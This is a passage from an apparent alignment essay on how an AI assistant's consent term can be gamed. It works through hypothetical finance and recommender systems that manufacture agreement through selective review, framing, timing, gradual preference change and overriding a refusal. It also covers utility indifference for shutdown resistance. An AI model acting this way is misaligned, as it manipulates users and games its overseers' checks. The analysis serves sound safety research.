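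An assistant can also produce agreement using only true information. Leaving out the lost cushion would create a false impression and break the information condition, but the assistant can choose what to find out. Suppose the plan suits 40 out of every 100 customers like this woman, and each customer agrees if the chance that it suits her is at least even. A thorough review would pass only those 40, and all 40 would agree. A quicker review would pass the same 40 and also 40 of the 60 whom the plan does not suit. Each of the 80 who pass would then have an even chance of being suited, so all 80 would agree, twice as many as after the thorough review.

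The assistant reports every result honestly and can tell each customer how often the quick review is wrong. The customer reasons correctly from what she hears. The assistant also hides nothing it knows, because it has not run the thorough review. Economists study this kind of choice about which review to run as "Bayesian persuasion". Alice could insist that customers should get the thorough review, but that would be a rule about the assistant's duties rather than a test of whether the customer was informed.

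Philosophers disagree about whether favorable wording violates any condition of valid consent. Director (2024), in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, argues that it does not. Choosing the more attractive of two equivalent descriptions does not deceive anyone, because both contain the same information, and it does not threaten anyone. On his view, if you buy a couch after the salesman tells you that 90% of his couches last over five years, your consent is valid even if you would have hesitated on hearing that 10% do not. Jason Hanna holds that framing does undermine consent, and concludes that consent matters less than people think. Chwang, in *Consent's Been Framed*, holds that framing poses a problem for valid consent in medicine if ignorance does, but that doctors can solve it by removing the framing effect. Director doubts that they can, because even when a doctor gives both figures,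 their order affects the patient's answer.

Both views cause a problem for Alice. If Director is right, a yes that depends on framing is valid and her reward must count it, so the assistant can use whatever wording gets the most agreement. If Hanna is right and there is no neutral wording, the reward must reject every yes that another wording would have changed, even when the assistant asked as fairly as it could. Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, replies to Hanna that a tendency to switch between equivalent descriptions does not by itself invalidate consent. That seems right for an ordinary conversation, but it also means that showing the woman would have refused a differently worded request is not enough to determine whether her consent was valid.

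Defaults are easier to classify. If the assistant treats silence as a yes, the woman may never have decided anything, in which case she has not consented. If she has to tap a button and "Accept" is just the larger one, she still makes the decision.

Director's defence assumes a doctor who acts in good faith and frames the options toward what the patient wants. He responds to the case of the man who bumps his rival off the subway car by saying that someone who must bump into people should do it harmlessly or helpfully, so the case rules out only harmful nudges. We can't assume the same good faith from Alice's assistant, because it is rewarded for a yes whether or not the plan suits the woman. Parmer (2023) describes this worry in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, arguing that people under a nudge can reason well and that the designer can use their reasoning to lead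 them to the designer's ends.

### Kumar's argument about power

In a forum post, *Consent across power differentials* (2024), Ramana Kumar asks how to respect the wishes of someone over whom you have a lot of control. Kumar argues that you can manipulate any indicator, requirement or metric you adopt for doing so, perhaps without meaning to.

The example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel, ask for and do in different environments, including how the child will respond to the babysitter's own manner. If crayons on the table lead the child to ask to draw, and a coat by the door leads the child to ask to go to the park, the babysitter can ask "What would you like to do?" with complete sincerity and already know the answer, having settled it by tidying the room. Leaving everything alone does not help much, because the coat's existing position also affects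 what the child asks for.

This can happen without bad intentions. Kumar mentions advertising and colonization, where the stronger side has its own agenda, but thinks a difficult core of the problem remains even when the stronger side acts from love or a strong sense of morality. Its power can come from physical strength, the support of others, intelligence, speed or knowledge. A finance assistant would mostly have the last three.

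The argument is weaker than it sounds when the stronger party has only moderate power. A child who hates the park will refuse it wherever the coat hangs, so $a(s)$, in the notation above, is 0 in every setting. Predictions about real children are also often wrong. Kumar establishes only that, to the extent that someone controls the setting and knows how answers depend on it, an answer is evidence about that person's choices as well as the other person's wishes.

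Kumar also thinks a single round of asking and agreeing is too simple, since respect includes leaving people room to change their minds and notice things they missed. This would help the woman who said yes on a good day if she could undo the merger a month later. But the assistant would also choose when to remind her that she could undo it, and some pension transfers cannot be undone.

Readers of the post suggested several solutions. One was for the stronger party to model the weaker one as well as it can, correct the model whenever it proves wrong, and then negotiate with it as an equal, giving it comparable intelligence and power. Another reader objected that many people are hard to model and that what they want is often indeterminate. Renzo's objection to Katya's inference also applies, because a deal with a model of the woman is a prediction about her, not her decision. If the model were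 accurate enough to negotiate for her, the stronger party could also use it to find the setting in which she says yes.

Kumar suspects that the only true solution may be to remove differences in power as far as possible, and some readers agreed. One observed that powerful people struggle to avoid sycophants even when they sincerely want to, because not seeming sycophantic is just one more requirement for a sycophant to meet. Others answered that parents and carers cannot give up their power without abandoning people who depend on them. A more modest suggestion was to limit what the stronger party knows, which is one reason to give children privacy. The assistant would then be prevented from learning how the woman's answers vary with the day.

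A further reply is to accept the steering. One reader argued that consent presupposes that a person is the best available judge of their own good, and that this is false of a baby near a hot stove. It might also be false of all of us compared with a superintelligence that truly wanted our good, at least where the dangers were too complex for us to understand. The same reader thought that people who can understand the options should get to choose. The woman can understand a pension merger, so even on this view the assistant should leave the decision to her. The reply also depends on the stronger party already having the right aims, whereas Alice added consent partly because her estimate of the plan's value might be wrong.

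### Paying only for valid consent

Alice may still want the stricter reward, and Singh offers a usable list of conditions that could be checked. Consent must be observable. The person giving it must act without coercion, hold true and complete beliefs, be mentally fit, actually intend to consent, pay attention, and meet legal requirements such as age. The recipient must not mislead the person giving consent or hold them in subjugation.

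These criteria exclude many of the methods. Forged agreement fails because the woman communicated nothing, threats fail as coercion, and lies and omissions fail on truth and honesty. The sign-up clause probably fails on attention. The complete and honest request on the day of the good news meets every criterion, unless "subjugation" includes cases where the assistant can predict the woman much better than she can predict it. On that reading, nobody could validly consent to anything a sufficiently capable assistant proposed, but without it the criterion omits the kind of power that worries Kumar.

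Renzo would add a requirement on the person receiving consent. In his central example, a father watching a security camera sees his estranged son about to take money from the father's car. He silently consents so that his son will not be a thief. Renzo thinks this consent is real but *defective*, because it removes the father's claim and still leaves the son with reason to apologize or explain. The father adjusted his will to what was going to happen anyway, when his will should have guided what happened. Similarly, a general might order a charge because the troops are about to charge regardless.

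This identifies a fault that the standard conditions can miss. Under the penalty of 4 in the earlier model, the assistant moves the money whatever the woman says. If she realizes this, she may agree just to avoid being overridden, and the log will show consent. This assistant fails Renzo's requirement because it would not have held back after a no. An assistant under a ban would have held back, so it passes, even if it carefully chose the setting that made a no unlikely. Renzo says that consent serves people badly when it merely tracks what others have decided to do, but his formal conditions concern how the receiver responds to the person's will, not how the receiver helped to form it.

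Kiener (2023) comes closer, holding that consent is voluntary only if the process of obtaining it fits certain principles of interpersonal justification. The assistant could not comfortably justify its timing to the woman by saying, "I asked you today because today you would say yes." But a capable assistant can choose among many settings in which to ask, and some that favor a yes will also have an innocent explanation, such as a pension quote that arrived that morning.

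A test that catches only some methods changes which one earns the most reward. Suppose the assistant earns 10 points if the woman agrees and the test accepts her agreement, and nothing otherwise. If a request gets a yes with probability $q$ and the test rejects that yes with probability $d$, the assistant earns $10\,q(1-d)$ points on average. The numbers below are invented.

| Request | Chance of a yes | Chance the test rejects it | Points without the test | Points with the test |
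|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to stop paying her bills | 0.95 | 1 | 9.5 | 0 |
| False claim about fees | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Omission of the lost cushion | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Complete request, best setting | 0.75 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Complete request, ordinary setting | 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Without the test, the assistant scores highest by threatening the woman. With it, the assistant gives her a complete and truthful explanation in the setting most likely to get her agreement, and loses only 2 points. She no longer faces threats or lies, which is reason enough to have the test. But if the assistant treats 100 such customers this way, 75 agree, and the test accepts all of them even though at least 35 would have refused in an ordinary setting. The test also has to be fairly reliable to achieve even this much. If it caught the omission only one time in twenty, leaving out the cushion would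 earn 7.6 points and become the best choice again.

Singh wants agents to assess consent before they act, whereas courts usually do so afterwards. Assessing it first is clearly better if the agent means well, but an optimizer can also use the test to find requests that will barely pass. Applying the test also requires evidence, which raises Kumar's problem again with a new indicator. If Alice measures understanding with a five-question quiz, the assistant has reason to teach the woman the five answers.

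The hardest cases for any such test involve *adaptive preferences*, which people form because their options are limited. Enoch considers a woman in a patriarchal, polygamous community who agrees to become a man's third wife. She consents to this life over the others her community offers, but not over life in a more equal society, so her agreement does not show that her options were just. But if her upbringing taught her to want this life, she might choose it over the more equal one too, and the comparison would reveal nothing wrong. Enoch discusses such preferences mainly in other work, where he argues that a choice lacks non-alienation, one of the values of autonomy, if injustice helped cause the preferences behind it in the relevant way.

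The finance assistant could produce something similar by moving the cash balance to the bottom of the screen and showing the woman every morning how much it has lost to inflation. After a year she may no longer want a cushion at all, a lasting change in her preferences and not just her answer. She is competent, knows the facts, and can refuse. Asking her again on different days and in different words would not reveal the influence, because she would say yes every time.

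## Whose consent counts when the system can change the person

After a year of inflation figures, the woman agrees to a plan she would originally have refused. The finance assistant helped change her mind, and it can now consult only her current view. Alice has to decide whether her consent term should record the answer the woman would have given at the start, the one she gives now, or the one she will give when she looks back.

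The choice between a person's earlier and later wishes can arise even when the AI has not influenced her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant must either override her current request or disregard the instruction she gave for exactly this situation.

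The choice is harder when the assistant can influence her. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn that easing her health worries raises her satisfaction more than encouraging good habits does. It would then help her adopt the diet she had asked it to prevent, and she would be truly satisfied.

### A model in which the judge can change

A Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, has states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process by adding the person's *cognitive state*, written $\theta$, which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods, and anything else that affects how she rates the system's actions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and each action can change the outside world, the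 cognitive state, or both. The woman can therefore rate the same transfer of savings differently once she no longer wants a cash cushion.

The paper treats these reward functions as whatever a good preference-learning method would output for the person at that moment. According to the paper, her "true" reward function, if she has one, is probably impossible to determine.

A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under the reward function of every cognitive state the person could reach. The case of the woman's savings is ambiguous because the best policy under her earlier reward function is to leave the cash alone, while the best policy under her later one is to invest it.

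To define influence, the paper needs a baseline, and it uses the *inaction policy* $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the sequences of cognitive states she goes through, compared with inaction. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best by that objective influences her:

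$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every optimal } \pi^*$$

where $\xi^\theta$ is the sequence of cognitive states. The definition is strict in one way, since a single best policy that leaves her as she would have been is enough to cancel the incentive. In another way it is very broad, because side effects count. An objective that rewards only random behavior has an influence incentive if random behavior happens to change the person. So does an objective that leads the assistant to explain pension fees honestly, if the model includes her beliefs in $\theta$ and she rates the merger differently once she knows the fees. An influence incentive is therefore not yet an incentive to manufacture consent.

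Alice can add the woman's cognitive state to the ordinary state, just as planners add a bit to record whether the woman has said yes. Carroll and colleagues show that this always works once Alice has decided how to score the histories, but to decide that, she must still choose which of the woman's selves does the rating.

### The conspiracy example

The paper's main example concerns a user called Bob (here a person, not a learning agent). At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self. The ordinary Bob rates each showing at −100 and would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer. The believing Bob rates each showing at +100 and would want the system to continue even if he stopped believing. A mathematically identical example in the paper's appendix gives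 the values for inaction, which are +10 for the ordinary Bob and −100 for the believing Bob.

Suppose Alice scores each step by the rating of whichever Bob is present. Over $H$ steps, doing nothing earns $10H$. Always showing the material earns

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

Inaction is better over two steps, by 20 to 0, but influence is better over three, by 100 to 30, and its lead grows with every further step.

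Bob refuses the first showing and agrees to all the others. A log of ten showings would list nine with consent, but nobody reading it could tell that the one violation had produced the nine agreements.

The same arithmetic applies to the finance assistant. The earlier penalty of 20 makes it obey a single refusal, because going ahead would lose it 10 points overall. Now suppose that one unauthorized transfer would go so well that the woman agreed to every later transfer, each worth 10 points. The assistant would break even after two transfers, including the first, and be 10 points ahead after three. A penalty large enough to deter one violation may be too small when that violation also secures later agreements. A ban on unauthorized transfers would block this route, but the assistant might still secure her agreement by other means, such as rearranging her screen.

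A stronger refusal only delays the problem. If the ordinary Bob rated the first showing at −1,000, influence would yield a higher total from the thirteenth step instead of the third. Carroll and colleagues argue that if his rating grew with the horizon so that influence never yielded a higher total, the believing Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and the two could keep raising their ratings in turn forever. They also point out that summing the ratings assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which is contested even for two stages of one life.

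Their Theorem 1 gives a more general condition. It applies to a finite, deterministic process with two cognitive states, in which the person changes only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and never changes back. Suppose each step is scored by the person as she is at the time, and some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step from the changed person than any policy can earn while leaving her unchanged. Then a sufficiently long horizon creates an influence incentive, because reaching the change takes a fixed number of steps, while the advantage per step keeps adding up and eventually outweighs any initial loss.

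The theorem applies to fewer cases than people might assume. It doesn't cover Bob's case, because inaction returns him to his ordinary self, though the arithmetic gives the same result. It also doesn't specify how long the horizon has to be. If the woman's changed self would rate the assistant only slightly higher, it might take decades before changing her yields more total reward than leaving her as she is.

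### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person does the rating. The table applies them to Bob over ten steps, starting from his ordinary self.

| Objective | Whose rating counts | Never influence | Always influence | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 | Influence |
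| Final | Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 | Influence |
| Initial | Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 | Inaction |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the system | 100 | −1,000 | Inaction |
| Constrained | Bob at each step, with influence forbidden | 100 | Not allowed | Inaction |
| Myopic | Bob now, for the next step only | 10 at the first step | −100 at the first step | Inaction |
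| Privileged | One Bob whom the designer picks | 100 or −1,000 | −1,000 or 1,000 | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every Bob, each with a veto | Allowed | Vetoed by ordinary Bob | Inaction |

**Real-time reward** comes closest to an ordinary consent term, because each act needs the agreement of the person as she is when it happens. Carroll and colleagues think it also resembles what recommender systems optimize when trained on clicks. Besides the incentive to create believers, it can give the system an incentive to override a refusal that the person would give in either of two cognitive states. Suppose she rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her first state, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in her second. She prefers inaction in both, but she rates everything higher in the second. Over three steps, the system therefore earns 45 by influencing her twice and then stopping, against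 15 for leaving her alone.

**Final reward** uses the last self's judgment of the whole history, so it treats approval in hindsight as consent. In Bob's case, influencing him earns a higher reward than not influencing him, 100 to 10, even over a single step, because the showing turns him into someone who approves of it. The paper compares this objective to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare a system's outputs after seeing them.

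The final objective also gives the system a reason to time its influence so that the person approves at the end. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but if his AI assistant motivates him to become one, he hates it. The policy with the highest final reward encourages him to write until the last step, then stops encouraging him. This is probably because he then becomes ambitious again and is pleased to have spent so much time on poetry.

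**Initial reward** protects the ordinary Bob completely, but it counts only what a person wanted at the start and ignores later withdrawal of consent. Suppose Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences. The best policy keeps him a believer, and if he recovers and asks it to stop, it influences him back into believing. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because a believer will say again that he wants more. A milder case is a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a man who endorses his own unhealthy thought patterns, and goes on encouraging them after he would have begun to question them.

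An objective based on the person's initial ratings may still change him. Derek's initial self wants to be a poet, so the best policy under this objective makes him one and keeps him at it, although the resulting Derek rates his life at −10 per step. The paper shows that such examples can be made arbitrarily bad. A person can consent to a goal without consenting to become someone who regrets it, but the objective doesn't distinguish between the two.

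**Natural shifts reward** tries to make room for ordinary change. It uses the selves the person would have had if the system had done nothing, so the woman's views about cash could change as she aged or found a safer job, and the assistant would follow. This stops the assistant from gaining by altering the judge. It does not stop influence altogether, because Derek would have stayed ambitious without the system, and his ambitious self still favors pushing him into poetry. It also gives no credit for a change of mind that would be an improvement, which is what people go to therapists and teachers for. (Some designs that use such a baseline also limit the person's responses or the information the system can use.)

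**Constrained real-time reward** allows the system only policies that leave the probabilities of the person's cognitive states exactly as inaction would. Among those, it picks the one her present self rates highest. This protects Derek, but in most of the paper's examples inaction is the only policy left. If cognitive states include beliefs, the finance assistant also can't tell the woman about her pension fees whenever that would change what she believes, so she could not give informed consent to anything she didn't already understand.

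Under **myopic reward**, the system chooses each action for the rating the person's present self will immediately give it. It cannot plan to obtain the person's later consent, but it can still do whatever pleases them now. An ordinary Bob is safe, but a believing Bob gets more of the same, and Derek gets pushed into poetry.

With **privileged reward**, Alice decides which self is right. She might pick the woman on a calm day when she has all the facts. One ambitious version is Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004), which aims at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. If Alice picks well, she gets a good standard, but she has chosen it for the woman. The standard may also depend on what someone would say in an ideal state that no one ever reaches. And as Derek's case shows, serving the self Alice picks can require turning the person into someone else.

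### Giving every self a veto

The paper's own proposal, **ParetoUD**, comes closest to unanimous consent. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

where $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total rating of policy $\pi$ by the self with cognitive state $\theta$. From these policies the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other policy in the set is better for one self without being worse for another.

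This can allow an AI system to influence a person. In one example, Taylor is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the system can persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but they and the present Taylor all think either is better than staying stuck, so the system is allowed to persuade Taylor either way.

More often, at least one of the person's possible selves objects. The ordinary Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, so the system does nothing, which seems right. It would probably do nothing with the woman's savings too, because her cautious self would veto the transfer, and that would cost her about $2,000 a year. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the objective is often too conservative to be useful. It also gives a veto to every self the person could become under *some* policy. If a sufficiently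 alarming series of messages could make the woman hate all investments, that version of her could veto a plan even though nobody would ever send the messages.

The veto can also be too weak. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can frighten him about dehydration into aiming for three, so that he drinks two. ParetoUD selects this policy, apparently because each possible Charlie prefers the extra water when judging by his own fixed level of anxiety. But the fright makes him more anxious, and his rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5.

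### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she rates nudges at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she won't welcome it. This example is mathematically identical to Bob's, but many people would side with the energized Diana over the tired one, whereas hardly anyone sides with the believing Bob.

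No formula that uses only the ratings and the possible changes can therefore protect Bob while nudging Diana. One objection is that the model must have left something out, because people care about how their preferences change. Carroll and colleagues agree that letting reward functions rate such changes directly would help, but they doubt that designers could elicit everything that matters. I think the objection is stronger than they allow in the case of consent. Diana may have signed up for a personal trainer last month, knowing that she would resent it, while Bob never agreed to anything of the kind. A consent term could record that history, which is separate from either self's rating of the next action. The record would not settle the matter, since Diana might have changed her mind about having a trainer.

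### How far ahead the system plans

Researchers have disagreed about whether short or long planning horizons make influence more likely. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by identifying three effects.

A longer planning horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing the woman's view of cash takes twelve monthly messages, an assistant that plans six months ahead cannot complete the change within its horizon, so training cannot reward it for doing that.

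It can also make influence worthwhile. Suppose the assistant earns 3 points in an ordinary month, 1 in a month when it sends messages that annoy her, and 5 a month once they have changed her mind. A year of messages loses the assistant 24 points, and after that it gains 2 points a month. An assistant that plans eighteen months ahead therefore leaves her alone, while one that plans three years ahead sends the messages. Bob's case works the same way, but influence becomes worthwhile over a much shorter planning period.

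The third effect favors longer horizons, because a short horizon leaves out later losses. Misleading clickbait headlines get more engagement today but less later, once users have become disillusioned. In the paper's example, a recommender that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead mostly chooses real news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Similarly, an assistant loses a customer's trust when she discovers that it slanted a request, but that loss affects its choice only if its horizon extends to her next few decisions.

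Together, these effects can make influence the better choice at some horizons but not at longer or shorter ones. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the better choice only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. In another example, influence is best for every odd horizon and for no even one. The authors don't expect real systems to behave like that, but the example shows that neither lengthening nor shortening the horizon is guaranteed to make people safer. A designer who lengthens it to remove the incentive for clickbait may also create an incentive to get users addicted.

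Alice may not know what horizon she has chosen. Suppose she trains the assistant to predict how many approvals each message will lead to over the next year, and has it send the message with the highest prediction. She then records the results and trains it again. The assistant seems myopic because it picks one message at a time. But if she repeats this often enough, and the predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that gets the most approvals over the full year. Carroll and colleagues prove a corresponding result for recommenders that choose each video by its predicted effect on a whole viewing session, though they add that poor predictions and changing conditions would weaken the result in practice.

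### Approval after the fact

Philosophers debated something very like the final-reward objective long before anyone trained an AI system on ratings. *Ratification* is agreement that a person gives after the act. In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents who restrict a child are wagering that the child will later see the wisdom of the restriction. He called this "future-oriented consent", which depends on what the child "will come to welcome" rather than what the child welcomes now.

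*Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1976) bases a general account of when people may coerce others for their own good on actual consent. The consent may come before or after the interference. Afterwards, it is enough that the person is disposed to consent if asked, or once given a relevant piece of information. An optimizer could easily exploit this last condition, since the finance assistant could move the money and maintain that the woman would approve if it explained.

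The obvious objection is that later consent cannot authorize an earlier act. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, replied to Carter that someone who can give up a right still has it until she gives it up, and found it "surpassingly mysterious" how she could give up an earlier right by consenting later. If the assistant moves the savings on Monday and the woman approves on Friday, it still had no permission when it moved them.

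In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) argues that consent rests on the same attitude whether it is given before or after an act. That attitude is not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. A person can take it toward something in the past, as Chwang did when a graduate student cited one of his drafts and then asked for permission.

This attitude is different from gratitude. Van De Veer later imagined hoodlums who knock you out and so keep you off a plane that explodes in flight. You may be glad they did it and still demand compensation. The woman could be glad of her extra $2,000 and still think that the assistant had no right to move her savings. So even if Chwang is right about ratification, a satisfaction score collected at the end of the year is weak evidence of it, because it measures how much she likes the result.

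The more serious objection is that a procedure can produce its own approval. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) holds that people's later, sincere acceptance of new beliefs does not justify converting them against their wishes. A final-reward objective would favor the conversion if the converts rated it highly enough. The debate between Carter and Van De Veer already included a case of brainwashing, and Chwang discusses a mad scientist who brainwashes bystanders into agreeing to what he did to them.

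Chwang answers that the view a person held before being brainwashed counts for more than the view the brainwashing produced. He admits that this does not cover children raised in a cult, who never had an earlier view to override. The same is true of children raised well, whose parents also instill the values the children later judge them by. For these cases he distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate ways of causing consent, and he counts brainwashing as illegitimate because it bypasses the person's rational faculties. He adds that brainwashing is not a special problem for ratification, or consent given afterward, because brainwashing someone into consenting beforehand is just as bad.

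I find that last point convincing, and it makes things harder for Alice. Insisting on prior consent doesn't protect her against an assistant that changes the woman before asking for consent. Chwang's test would catch brainwashing, but it would miss the case of the woman who reads accurate inflation figures every morning, because she uses her rational faculties throughout. He leaves others to work out a full account of legitimate causes.

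Van De Veer objected that ratification leaves the morality of an act to chance, because lightning might strike the person before she can approve. One of Chwang's replies is that we can judge the act by what the agent reasonably expected, as we do when a surgeon has been tricked into believing that a patient consented. That standard is fair to parents and surgeons, but the better an optimizer is at producing approval, the more reasonable its expectation of approval becomes, and a perfect brainwasher would have the best grounds of all. An expectation of ratification can therefore excuse an optimizer only if the expected approval doesn't depend on the optimizer's influence, which is much harder to check.

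People may also change their minds more than once. Tziporah Kasachkoff asks what to say about someone who becomes grateful for an interference and later regrets it again. The final-reward objective uses the person's view at the end of the horizon. That endpoint is arbitrary, and in Derek's case it gives the assistant a reason to arrange which self is present then. Chwang points out that prior consent has a similar problem, since people also waver before an act and may be drunk when they give their last answer. Joel Feinberg would rely on the person's most voluntary decision, which is a version of privileged reward. Dworkin suggests that an earlier consent can override later dissent if it expressly ruled that dissent out.

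Dworkin's suggestion fits the user who told her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food, but Chwang doubts that it works in every case. If a woman signs a request to be euthanized should she become mildly senile, and later is mildly senile but no longer wants to die, it is far from clear that a doctor may go ahead. The finance assistant could face a milder version of this problem if its user agreed in January to a plan that she could not cancel. She might have good reasons for binding herself, but a system that gains from her January answer also has an incentive to suggest that she give up the right to cancel.

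Later approval is most plausible as a justification when someone must act before the person can decide. Mill's example is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Chwang thinks later consent explains well why an onlooker may pull him back. According to the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, a study of Mill's position, the man's ignorance justifies the restraint, and only while nobody can warn him. Either explanation gives the assistant little reason to go ahead with the pension merger before asking the woman, because the merger can wait until Friday.

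## Cutting the link between influence and reward

Even if the merger waits until Friday, the assistant can spend the week trying to influence the woman's answer. Alice could try to remove its reason for doing so. Influence has led to reward so far because the assistant's message changes the woman's attitude, her attitude determines her answer, and her answer determines the reward. If Alice breaks this causal chain before it reaches the reward, the assistant can still influence the woman but gains nothing from it.

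### A test for the incentive

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to check whether a design cuts the link between influence and reward. It represents the situation as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose nodes stand for the system's decision, its rewards and other relevant factors, and whose arrows show what affects what.

A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if its decision can affect its reward by way of $X$. To check this, imagine that the system could choose its decision's effect on $X$ separately from its effect on everything else. If that extra choice would make a difference to the expected reward, the incentive exists. In symbols,

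$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o] \quad \text{for every optimal } \pi^*$$

where $o$ is what the system observes before deciding, $U$ is the total reward, and $U_{X_d}$ is the total reward if $X$ alone took the value that some decision $d$ would have given it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows such an incentive exactly when a line of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to a reward. The finance assistant's graph contains the line

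$$\text{message} \to \text{attitude} \to \text{answer} \to \text{reward}$$

so it allows an incentive to control the woman's attitude and her answer. Her attitude before the assistant first wrote to her also affects the reward, but no arrow leads to it from the message, so the assistant has no incentive to control that. If the bank needs her fingerprint, a line remains even without a consent term, running from her answer through the transfer to the reward.

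An instrumental control incentive is narrower than Carroll and colleagues' influence incentive, which covers any change that all the best policies bring about. An assistant that changes the woman's views as a side effect, without gaining from the change, does not have that narrower incentive over her views.

Alice can apply the test without knowing any probabilities, but she needs to know which arrows exist. $G$ measures how strong an incentive is, but the test cannot, because it does not use probabilities. Neither the test nor $G$ distinguishes honest explanations from slanted ones.

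*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) separates good influence from bad by its effect on the person. An incentive to influence someone's action is a manipulation incentive if the influence leaves that person worse off, and a cooperation incentive if it leaves them better off. Under this definition, the honest adviser is not manipulative, but neither is an assistant that tricks the woman into a plan that really does improve her life. Alice wanted a consent term partly to rule out that kind of trick.

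Researchers still use these graphs. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists manipulation, deception and the polarization of a recommender's users among the problems researchers have modeled with them. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis descriptive because it derives incentives from an existing graph. The paper proposes measuring whether an incentive changes an agent's behavior.

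### Paying for refusals as well

Alice can cut the link between influence and reward by making a yes and a no worth the same to the assistant. The idea comes from work on shutting AI systems down. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) credits Stuart Armstrong with *utility indifference*, which gives a system that shuts down the reward it would have expected if it had kept running, so it has no reason to resist. A *refusal credit* applies the same idea to consent by rewarding the assistant for not doing something the person has refused.

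With a bonus of 5 and a penalty of 20, a yes to the reorganization is worth 15 points and a no is worth nothing. A refusal credit of 15 makes a no worth as much as a yes, so the stake falls to zero. For influence that deducts 1 point, $G$ falls from 6.5 to −1.

The credit has to match the reward a yes would have earned. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes a naive version of utility indifference that gives the system only the reward it could expect once it has reached the state with the shutdown button. Such a system may still go out of its way to avoid that state. Alice would make the equivalent mistake if she credited the assistant with the reward it can expect once the woman has refused. Under a penalty of 20, that reward is zero, so the stake would stay at 15.

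Even a correct credit for the reorganization causes problems in other cases, because it makes requests valuable in themselves. The table shows the value of each answer for the reorganization and for a useless transfer that loses 2 points. Every row includes the penalty of 20.

| Other terms | Reorganization, yes | Reorganization, no | Useless transfer, yes | Useless transfer, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
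| Bonus of 5 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Bonus of 5, credit of 15 for any refusal | 15 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Bonus of 5, credit matched to each act | 15 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| No bonus, credit matched to each act | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With a flat credit of 15, the assistant earns most from the useless transfer when the woman refuses it. If she agrees to 40% of plain requests, the assistant averages 10.2 points per request. If it words the request so badly that she always refuses, it earns 15, so Alice's change gives it an incentive to manufacture refusals instead of consent.

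Matching the credit to each act removes that incentive, but every request for a useless transfer still earns 3 points whatever the woman says. If the bonus is dropped as well, these requests earn nothing, which is another reason to drop it.

Even then, the assistant can still gain by requesting the reorganization. If both answers are worth $c$ points, a request earns $c$ minus the effort of asking. The assistant does best to ask every day if that is positive and never to ask if it is negative. Alice could reward only one request a month, but the assistant would then choose the request with the largest credit. If the credit depends on its own estimate of a plan's worth, it could propose something absurdly ambitious and earn a large credit when the woman turned it down.

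The credit also removes the reason to explain. Under a ban, the full explanation in the earlier example gained the assistant 1 point overall. With the credit, the same explanation only loses it 1 point. An indifferent assistant has no reason to deceive the woman or to help her understand.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, offer a more careful version. In their example, a robot hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. At the door, it loses a point if it asks for ID, and another if a human spot check finds a mistake. At the bar, it gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses one for each drink to someone without.

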